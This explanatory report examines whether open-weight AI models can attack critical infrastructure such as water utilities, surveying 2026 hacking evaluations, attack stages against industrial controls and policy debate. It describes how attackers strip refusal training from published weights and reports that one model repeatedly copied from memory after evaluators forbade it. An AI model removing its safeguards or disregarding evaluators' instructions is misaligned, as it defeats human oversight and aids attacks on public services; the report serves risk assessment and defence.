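# Open AI models and attacks on critical infrastructure: present danger and the evidence of a threshold

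## Open models, industrial systems and the argument in outline

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electric power, drinking water, sewage treatment, fuel pipelines and hospitals. In 2026, AI models became good enough at breaking into computer networks that security agencies began to worry about what would happen once anyone could download a model that capable. A common view is that current open-weight models cannot do serious damage to a power grid or a waterworks, but that later ones may be able to before anyone has secured those systems. Testing that view requires several kinds of evidence, from laboratory exercises to counts of badly protected equipment, and care in defining "dangerous".

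### Weights and their release

A language model is a set of numbers, billions of them according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Training adjusts the numbers, at great expense, until the model gives useful answers. They are then stored in files, which are easy to copy. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the files on servers they control, and users send requests to those servers and get answers back. Developers of open-weight models post the files for download, often on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai (the GLM series), DeepSeek and Moonshot (Kimi), though OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also publish some.

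People often use "open-weight" and "open source" as synonyms, but Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* distinguishes them by what the developer releases. A fully open-source model comes with its source code and training data as well as its weights, while the developer of an open-weight model keeps the data and training code secret. The difference matters a good deal to researchers studying how a model was made, but much less for misuse, because someone can run or alter a model with only the weights.

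A user can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, run it on servers rented from a cloud company, or send requests to a company that hosts it. The host can see abuse and close the account, much like the provider of a closed model. The commentator Hammer points out that OpenAI and Microsoft were able to cut off several state-sponsored groups in February 2024 because those groups were using hosted models. Nobody has that control when attackers run the model on a server they own.

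A very large open model is free to download but expensive to run. In April 2026 Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, guessed that a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos would need roughly a hundred high-end graphics processors, at about $10,000 a day, though he warned readers not to rely on the figure. Using a hosted model costs far less because the host spreads the cost of the machines over many customers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker therefore has to choose between the lower price of a hosted model and the privacy of running one independently, though the trade-off is less severe for smaller models.

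An open release differs from any other product launch because the developer cannot take it back. The maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, add filters, ban users, repair a failed safeguard, or withdraw the model. AISI notes that publication permanently ends all of these options, since copies can spread to private systems that no one monitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same point in a July 2026 statement on the company's website. The developer's last chance to act is therefore before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The company cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

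Developers and users still have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and count on it not to change unexpectedly. AISI lists these benefits and adds that some of its own safety research depends on access to weights.

### A small waterworks

In July 2026 attackers shut down the operating controls of the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota. The plant and the city's well were offline for nearly two hours before public works staff restored service. The city reported no physical damage and no effect on water quality, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*. The attack was part of a wave that hit more than 30 community water utilities in the state, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota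 water utilities* (2026).

A utility of this kind has two sorts of computer system. Its office network, or information technology (IT), handles email, billing and records. Its operational technology (OT) monitors and controls the physical process. The lowest layer of the OT consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which The Bond Buyer describes as small industrial computers that run the pumps, valves, filters and chemical dosing. A PLC might read the water level in a tower and start a pump when the level drops below a target value, called a setpoint. Staff watch the plant and give it orders through a higher layer of screens and software, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

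An OT failure can stop a utility's water or send it where it should not go, while an office computer failure loses data or time. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) explains that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt industrial systems, so even a failed attack may interrupt service, and that testing and upgrades carry the same risk. Operators therefore put off maintenance that an office would do routinely.

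Hammer writes that thirty years ago, someone had to walk into the building to change how a plant dosed its chemicals. Today the operator checks the plant from home and the vendor logs in from another state. Small utilities usually have no OT security staff, and some rely on consumer remote-access programs, as the security firm Tenable told Help Net Security.

Suppose someone wants to interfere with a plant like Braham's, and the utility keeps its control network separate from its office network, as security agencies advise. The attacker first has to enter the office network, perhaps with a stolen password, and then cross into the control network through whatever link the utility has left between them. The attacker then has to map the equipment, learning which controller runs which pump and what normal operation looks like. The next step is to gain control, meaning the ability to give orders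 through the operators' screens or directly to the PLCs. Finally, the orders must produce a physical effect, which takes knowledge of the process as much as of computers. The attacker has to know how fast the tank fills, which changes will set off an alarm or trip an automatic shutdown, and how soon somebody will switch to manual.

Real attacks have stopped at different points along this path. At a Mexican water utility, attackers used Claude to find the monitoring interfaces but failed to breach the operational controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. In February 2020, ransomware spread from a gas operator's office network into its control network and locked the monitoring screens. The ransomware never touched the controllers, Hammer notes, citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, but the company shut its pipeline for about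 two days because staff could no longer monitor it. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, intruders guessed the password to a control screen and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

The Muleshoe intruders did not have to cross an office network. A controller or control screen that anyone can reach from the internet lets an attacker skip the early stages. Such exposure is common. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, in which 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a first way into industrial networks, up from 33% a year earlier. The capability a model needs therefore depends heavily on the target. An ability that is useless against a well-run power company may be more than enough to attack a pumping station that still uses its factory password.

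Even an attack that has a physical effect may not do serious harm. A bad setpoint may only trigger a safety shutdown, and a town can run its pumps by hand for a while. Published definitions of "serious" differ. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), and his co-authors count an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would set the threshold for emergency shutdown orders at ten deaths or $100 million. Braham's two hours without automatic controls fall far below both thresholds. So does every American incident that Hammer reviews. He finds no cyberattack that has blacked out the US grid, taken control of a US gas pipeline or sent contaminated water to an American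 tap.

### Uplift, marginal risk and three senses of "dangerous"

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing how people do on a task with and without AI help. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) lists such studies among the evaluations that governments need. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

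Marginal risk is the risk that one particular release adds to what existing tools and models make possible. It can be much smaller than uplift, which is measured against what attackers can do unaided. In an invented example, a group reaches a plant's controllers in 10% of attempts unaided, 22% with an older open-weight model and 25% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points, but it adds only three to what the older model made possible. Its developer may fairly call the release a small step, but five such releases can together increase the risk substantially, even if none looked important individually.

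This is why a finding of low marginal risk is less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers doubted the model raised the danger by much, because much of what it could do might already be possible.

In its most demanding sense, "dangerous" means that a model can do harm alone. Someone may name a target, such as the Braham waterworks, or name none, and the model carries the attack through every stage to a physical effect without human help. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten models plan attacks on industrial systems. Frenos stressed that its results did not show models choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction, Yeni Şafak reported.

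A model can also be dangerous because it gives real help to unskilled attackers who could not otherwise have found the controller or known what to do with it. This would increase the number of possible attackers, and people worry that the threat of retaliation would not deter some of them. Meserole told the subcommittee that fairly unsophisticated criminals already profit from AI-written ransomware. Those crimes target office networks, so they don't show how far the same people would get in attacking a pump.

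A model can also be a real help to a skilled group, such as a state-backed team that knows industrial equipment. Such a team could probably disrupt one small waterworks without AI, but a model might let it attack three hundred towns in a weekend instead of thirty. Meserole makes a related point that skilled attackers may have thought small operators with weak defences not worth the effort, and automation reduces that effort. Since the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, this could matter even if individual attacks became no more sophisticated.

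In practice, a model can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. A model that always stalls halfway through a simulated network may still write a working script for someone who knows where to use it. Test results about autonomous attacks therefore cannot settle whether a model helps people, and a case in which AI helped a skilled team is weak evidence of whether it would help beginners.

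### The argument

In April 2026, Lambert summarized and rejected the worry that digital infrastructure will not be ready by the time an open-weight equivalent of Mythos exists. The argument has four premises when spelled out for power, water and similar systems.

1. Today's open-weight models fall short of causing serious damage to infrastructure.
2. Open-weight models reach the abilities of closed models after a lag.
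3. Safeguards will not hold once the weights are public.
4. Hardening (patching, separating networks, replacing weak passwords, monitoring) takes longer than the lag.

Let *L* be the time between a closed model first having the dangerous ability and an unguarded model having it too, and let *H* be the time from the same starting point until the systems are secure. If *H* is greater than *L*, an unguarded model and unready systems coexist for *H* − *L*. With a lag of six months and three years of hardening, again invented figures, that is two and a half years. Utilities can shorten this period by starting work before a closed model has the ability. In practice, *H* varies across thousands of operators, and attackers can choose among the slowest.

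If open-weight models can already carry out attacks on critical infrastructure, the exposed period has begun and the conclusion understates the danger. If open-weight models stop following closed ones, safeguards survive release, or utilities strengthen their defences before open-weight models catch up, the period may never come. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that closed models will acquire the ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two closed models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although the testers had planted no deliberate route in. Breaking into industrial equipment is a further step that needs separate tests.

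Two bodies of evidence bear on the present shortfall. The first is testing on simulated networks (cyber ranges) and on simulated or real industrial equipment. Tests can mislead in both directions. AISI's ranges have lacked active defenders, which makes the models look more capable, while Frenos used a fairly simple set of supporting tools, which may have held them back. Sabin reported that in the Frenos tests the strongest foreign open-weight model produced a successful attack plan in 36.2% of attempts, against roughly 90% for the three best models. Producing a plan is still well short of causing physical damage. The second body of evidence is the record of actual attacks. It is thinnest for attacks that use open models, because attackers who run a model on their own server leave no account for a hosting company to inspect.

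Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests and comparing release dates. Recent estimates from AISI and from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, fall between four and seven months. The lag may not persist, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps keep the lag short. Meserole warned that it transfers the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

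Evidence on safeguards comes from people who try to remove them. Monitoring and account bans require control over access, so they don't work on private copies of a model. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI judges that users with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions with refusals removed. The premise that users can remove safeguards is weaker for hosted models, because the company running the model can still filter and monitor use.

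The speed of hardening depends on equipment, budgets and staff, which AI tests don't measure. The useful evidence comes from inspections and repeated counts of exposed equipment. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that the security firm Securin found 791 controllers of a single Rockwell model still reachable online on 17 November 2026. That was nearly four months after the summer's attacks, in which the FBI had seen intruders tampering with that model, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Securin sells security services, and its single count gives no rate, so it would take a series of counts to show that hardening is slower than the lag.

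### Two ways to reject it

Some critics think the argument is wrong to place the danger in the future. In August 2026 US agencies warned that attackers were already using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in sectors including water and energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). Two months earlier the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the call as an admission that nobody can still confine strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users. On this view, saying "not yet" encourages utilities to wait when they should be changing passwords now.

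The view is strongest as a claim about help to skilled groups. It is weaker as a claim about open-weight models in particular, because an attack that used AI may have used a closed model. Hammer found no court case or agency advisory proving that a named attacker had run an open-weight model on a private server. He argues that private servers have no off switch, but says explicitly that he is not describing a documented incident.

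Other critics hold that the danger is remote, or that help to defenders outweighs it. Those who make the first claim dispute what models can do, while those who make the second could accept all four premises and still favour release. Lambert has argued for both. In April he pointed out that a working attack system needs tools and costly computing as well as weights, so a Mythos-class model would strengthen the best attackers without making every teenager dangerous. By October he believed that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and he saw little public sign of new harm more than a month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) compares even an accidental release of Mythos itself to an acceleration of existing trouble, and notes that finding a flaw is only one step towards exploiting it. He also admits to being nervous about the forecast, with good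 reason, since a month or two without visible harm is weak evidence about attacks that are rare and slow to prepare.

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need strong models too, and that closed ones sometimes refuse to help them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so it used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported. More than 70 companies made the general argument in a public letter that month, and Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also objects that a policy built around keeping models away from bad actors concentrates power in a few companies and draws attention away from hardening systems. For Braham, the practical question is whether a town with no OT security staff could use a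 better model to defend itself before someone else used one to attack it.

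## Tests of open models on general hacking tasks

Most tests of AI hacking ability cover only the early part of an attack on a well-run waterworks, which goes through ordinary office computers. They use common software and simulated company networks, with no pumps or controllers. A model that fails these tests probably can't, on its own, reach the controls of a plant that keeps them well separated from its office network, but passing doesn't show that a model could carry out the industrial part of the attack. In June 2026 the best open-weight model could neither finish a long simulated attack nor write a complete exploit for a browser flaw. By the end of October open-weight models had done both, though they still failed the harder tests far more often than they passed.

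### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and keeping an attack going

Finding a flaw means spotting a programming mistake that an outsider could abuse. The work is mostly reading code or probing a running website, and a wrong guess has little consequence.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to use the mistake to take control of the program. Many mistakes only let an outsider crash it, and modern software has protections meant to stop a crash from leading to anything worse. The attacker has to get past these protections in stages, first reading and changing the program's memory and then running their own code, and an attempt that is almost right may achieve nothing.

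To keep an attack going for hours or days, the attacker must also remember which passwords open which machines, notice when a tool has silently failed, and give up on dead ends. Two models that look almost equal when tested on single steps can perform very differently over a long attack. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack with 99% reliability, it finishes the whole attack about 72% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 32 times). At 95% per step, it finishes about 19% of the time. These figures are invented, and a real model can often retry a failed step, so its chance of finishing depends on how often it gets stuck for good.

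GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performs unevenly across the three abilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it on a par with leading US models at security investigations and at discovering flaws. It did much worse at exploiting them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, gave models known flaws and scored how far each got towards a working exploit. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

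CAISI also set the models 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, another leading Chinese open-weight model, CAISI estimated about 32% from a subset of the challenges. Both open-weight models were well behind GPT-5.5 on this test, although the flaw-finding results alone would have suggested that open-weight models had caught up.

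### AISI's short tasks and "The Last Ones"

In July 2026 AISI published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which it considered a candidate for the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them:

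| Level | Typical solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how long it can work. The score is the average share of attempts that succeeded.

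GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the strongest closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. GLM-5.2's results at the harder levels matter because a model that kept up only on easy tasks would be much less useful to an attacker who already had some skill. The evidence is weakest at the expert level, though, which had only eight tasks. Closed models had also improved in the meantime. Mythos Preview, announced in April, succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

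AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" because it does not regard short tasks as a substitute for a whole attack, in which the attacker must link dozens of steps across many machines. The range imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections, and the attack path through it has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the path. According to TechInformed, the path starts with reconnaissance and an attack on a website. The model must then steal credentials, move between machines, compromise the system the company uses to build its software, and finally copy out data.

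Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its overall progress matched that of the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

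GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind it on a long one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open-weight models can look strong on the surface yet generalise less well than closed models. He may be right, although his company sells closed models, and the data are consistent with other explanations. AISI points out that the cause of a stall can't be determined from the stall alone. The model may lack the knowledge to do step 12, or it may have lost track of a long operation. The difference matters for forecasting because a developer might fix the second problem with better supporting software, without adding any knowledge of hacking. AISI also gives its range results less weight than its short-task results because it has only a few ranges.

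Step counts can also overstate a model's progress. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 11 has done less than a third of the work.

"The Last Ones" corresponds to the middle stages of an attack on a town's water supply. It begins after the attacker has a foothold in the office network and ends with stolen data, without reaching the control network.

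### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results within a week of the launch in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They called the assessment preliminary because the way they had to host the model limited them to a few tests.

One of these was ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing on which GLM-5.2 had done poorly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. As CAISI explains, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw before building the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark checks for 16 achievements, or flags, ranging from reaching the faulty code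 and causing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the target run any instructions they like. The score is the share of available flags the model captures.

A model can therefore score fairly well without producing a finished exploit, as Kimi K3 did. The table compares its results with those of GLM-5.2 and the leading US models. The exact percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

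| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flags captured | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The difference is starkest in the middle row, where Kimi K3 completed no exploits for these flaws and the best closed models succeeded on about half. A partial exploit is worth very little to an attacker working alone with the model. A skilled exploit writer might get more out of one, since the model has already done some of the early work, but ExploitBench doesn't measure how much time that would save.

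On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. That is a significant finding for an open-weight model, but it rests on a single run, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. There are many small utilities, so a low success rate protects any one town better than it protects towns as a group. If the true rate is one in ten and runs are independent, an attacker who tries seven similar networks has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least one.

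CAISI also places models on a single scale of hacking ability, using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each task. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 10% chance to about 53%. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 scored above GLM-5.2, but its score is much less certain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

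The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but is far behind at exploits. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so any such outputs would have taught Kimi K3 little about exploits. This explanation is speculative and depends on an allegation. If it is correct, the weakness comes from the training data, and a developer could fix it by collecting or producing better data.

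The security firm Irregular ran the same two open-weight models on its own machines, using three of its own test sets. Atomic Tasks are short technical problems, CyScenarioBench consists of attacks with several dependent stages, and FrontierCyber asks for original research into flaws in real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved three Atomic Tasks and nothing in the other two sets. It often completed reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to finish the attack. Irregular found GLM-5.2's technique on short problems comparable to that of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but those closed models did better on complete scenarios. AISI had seen much the same on different tests, so the stall at step 11 is less likely to have been specific to one range.

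In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 produced the first confirmed CyScenarioBench solution that the firm had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular found that Kimi K3 kept track of an attack better than GLM-5.2 and recovered more often when an approach failed, but it still solved nothing in FrontierCyber. At the end of 2025, every model with a published result had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, and closed models only began to solve its scenarios in early 2026. Irregular attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability and efficiency over long operations, and less to basic security knowledge.

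### GLM-5.3 and other models since August

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it has 320 billion parameters, less than half of GLM-5.2's 750 billion, so it should need less hardware. Within three months several organisations had tested it, and their results changed the evidence on how well open models handle exploits.

In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Kumari (2026) writes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it did so in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 also took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks from a private Anthropic test on which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6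 had no success.

These figures count only complete exploits, so the better comparison is with the 0 of 41 that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored in July, not the 32.2% that Kimi K3 scored for flags. The test conditions differed, but the rise from none to about one attempt in eight is a real change. GLM-5.3 roughly matched the restricted Mythos Preview but was still behind the best models of the summer, which reached code execution on about half of the ExploitBench flaws in the joint AISI and CAISI test.

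Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for limits on dangerous open releases, so its word alone is not enough, but the US government's assessment supports its findings. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, though still behind the leading US systems.

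*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, from the research group Epoch AI (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), describes a more practical test in which GLM-5.3 attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the repaired browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to find the flaws and built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded a malicious page. The computing cost about $1,000, and Epoch AI found that the method worked reliably.

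ExploitBench gives a model the patch along with the flaw, which is realistic because attackers have both whenever a vendor publishes a fix that users have not installed. Industrial operators often put off updates, so they may stay exposed for a long time. However, Epoch AI tested a browser, and the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could do the same with the software in a pumping station.

On long attacks the improvement was smaller. In October, Irregular published results that included both successful multistage attacks and violations of instructions, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. This standard is generous, since a scenario counts even if the model failed every other attempt. In the successful runs, GLM-5.3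 reached protected services, opened new routes through the simulated networks and coordinated work across several machines. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The sets of scenarios were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

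The Israeli company A Security, which sells AI-based security testing, has run the only outside test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company built new web applications, each with 14 planted flaws and some realistic defences, and gave every model the same 100 leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86% and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. Both matched or beat the five closed models in the test, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

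The ranking is less impressive than it sounds. In an application with 14 flaws, scores of 93% and 86% differ by only one flaw, thirteen against twelve. The company included no Anthropic model, and its own four-agent software organised the attacks, so the models had much less planning to do than on a range. The test does show that open-weight models can do very well on short, well-defined work against web applications, at least when someone else has built good tools around them.

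The only scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from Moonshot. The company removed hacking-related material from the model's training data because it did not want an open release to advance the frontier of hacking ability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot scored the model at 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. The filtered model still beat its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the scores when the newspaper reported them, and no outside test has appeared since. The benchmark is private, so the 81.0% can't be compared with the ExploitBench figures.

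### Why the scores may be too high or too low

The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. In "The Last Ones" no defender watches for intruders, no security software interferes, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The testers also built in a route to the goal, so a model that gets stuck can keep trying to find it, whereas a real network may have no such route. The joint assessment mentions all of these limits, and they are reason to hesitate before concluding from Kimi K3's one complete run that it could carry out a similar attack on a bank or a large power company.

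The missing defenders and the free foothold in these tests matter less for the weakest targets. A test without defenders is close to realistic for a small water utility, which may have nobody watching its network at night. A free foothold also makes less difference if the attacker has already stolen a password or the utility has left a remote-access program open to the internet.

Memorised answers can also inflate scores. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source software, and Qazinform reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. In some of those runs, the model may have recalled published material rather than discovered a flaw. In a further test, Irregular explicitly forbade copying from memory, but the model repeatedly did it anyway. This weakens GLM-5.3's flaw-finding results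 more than its CyScenarioBench results, which came from a separate evaluation. GLM-5.3 also did well on A Security's applications, which were new, so no model could have seen them in training. An attacker can still use a working method that the model recalled, but recall doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has written about.

Other features of the tests push scores down. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined group would spend weeks on such work, which might include adjusting instructions to suit a model or giving it better tools and a way to keep notes during a long attack. Even small differences in set-up change results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint test later the same month.

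Token limits may also reduce models' performance. AISI checked this for the short tasks by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The effect is less certain on the range, where a model that works slowly but steadily could reach the 100-million-token limit while still making progress. An attacker with their own server could let it keep running. More tokens would probably help a model like GLM-5.2 less, because it had stopped advancing.

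One independent benchmark suggests that the official tests may understate open models' hacking ability. The security researcher Noah Lebovic, who writes the blog Dual Use, asked models to rediscover and exploit flaws that researchers had found in real systems, including one that allowed the takeover of accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 across the ten scenarios, whereas in AISI's tests the newer GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only on short tasks. Ten scenarios from one researcher are weak evidence against AISI's 70 tasks, but they are closer to what intruders ordinarily do.

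*DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, April 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 on the same benchmark. However, it approached the scenarios differently, so the two models together could do more than either could alone. Testing models one at a time can therefore understate the threat, because an attacker can run both.

AISI and CAISI switched off the external safeguards on the closed US models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers can't switch these safeguards off, so a criminal who signs up for a closed model may get far less from it than the 20 exploits out of 41 achieved in testing. The open-weight models kept their trained refusals, but these hardly interfered with the tests. For someone without special access, the best open-weight model may therefore be closer to the best tool available than the table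 of results implies.

The benchmarks also test models without human help. Kumari describes sessions in which Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one, the model found several in a browser's code engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network-facing devices. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working Chrome exploit from two publicly known flaws after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. The researchers were specialists who knew what to ask for, so the sessions show little about what a beginner could do. But they do show that a model that completes an exploit in only one of eight attempts by itself can be much more effective when an expert uses it.

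## Tests against industrial control systems

An attacker who has got through a waterworks' office network still has to operate the industrial equipment behind it, and skill with ordinary computers may help less there. Researchers published several tests of this part of an attack during 2026. Early in the year, the best models made almost no progress on a simulated industrial network. By October, frontier models had moved a robotic arm in a laboratory built to resemble a factory. Only two of the tests include scores for open-weight models. The best closed models scored higher in both, although good tools removed much of the difference in one.

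### Why office skills may not carry over

Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) point out in *CritBench* that most tests of AI hacking use ordinary computing environments, where errors come with detailed explanations. Attackers learn a lot from such messages, but an industrial device may return unfamiliar binary data or nothing at all. Industrial devices also use their own protocols, the fixed formats in which machines exchange readings and commands. Some require a strict sequence of exchanges before anything else will work. A model trained mostly on web text has probably seen far fewer examples of these protocols than of web traffic.

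The attacker also has to understand the physical process. Even if they can change any number in a PLC, they may not know whether a 40 is the water level in a tower, the speed of a pump or a leftover value that nothing uses. If it is the level at which a pump starts, the effect of changing it depends on the size of the tank and how much water the town uses at that hour. Office networks rarely pose this problem, since copying a file from a server has the same result whatever the company makes.

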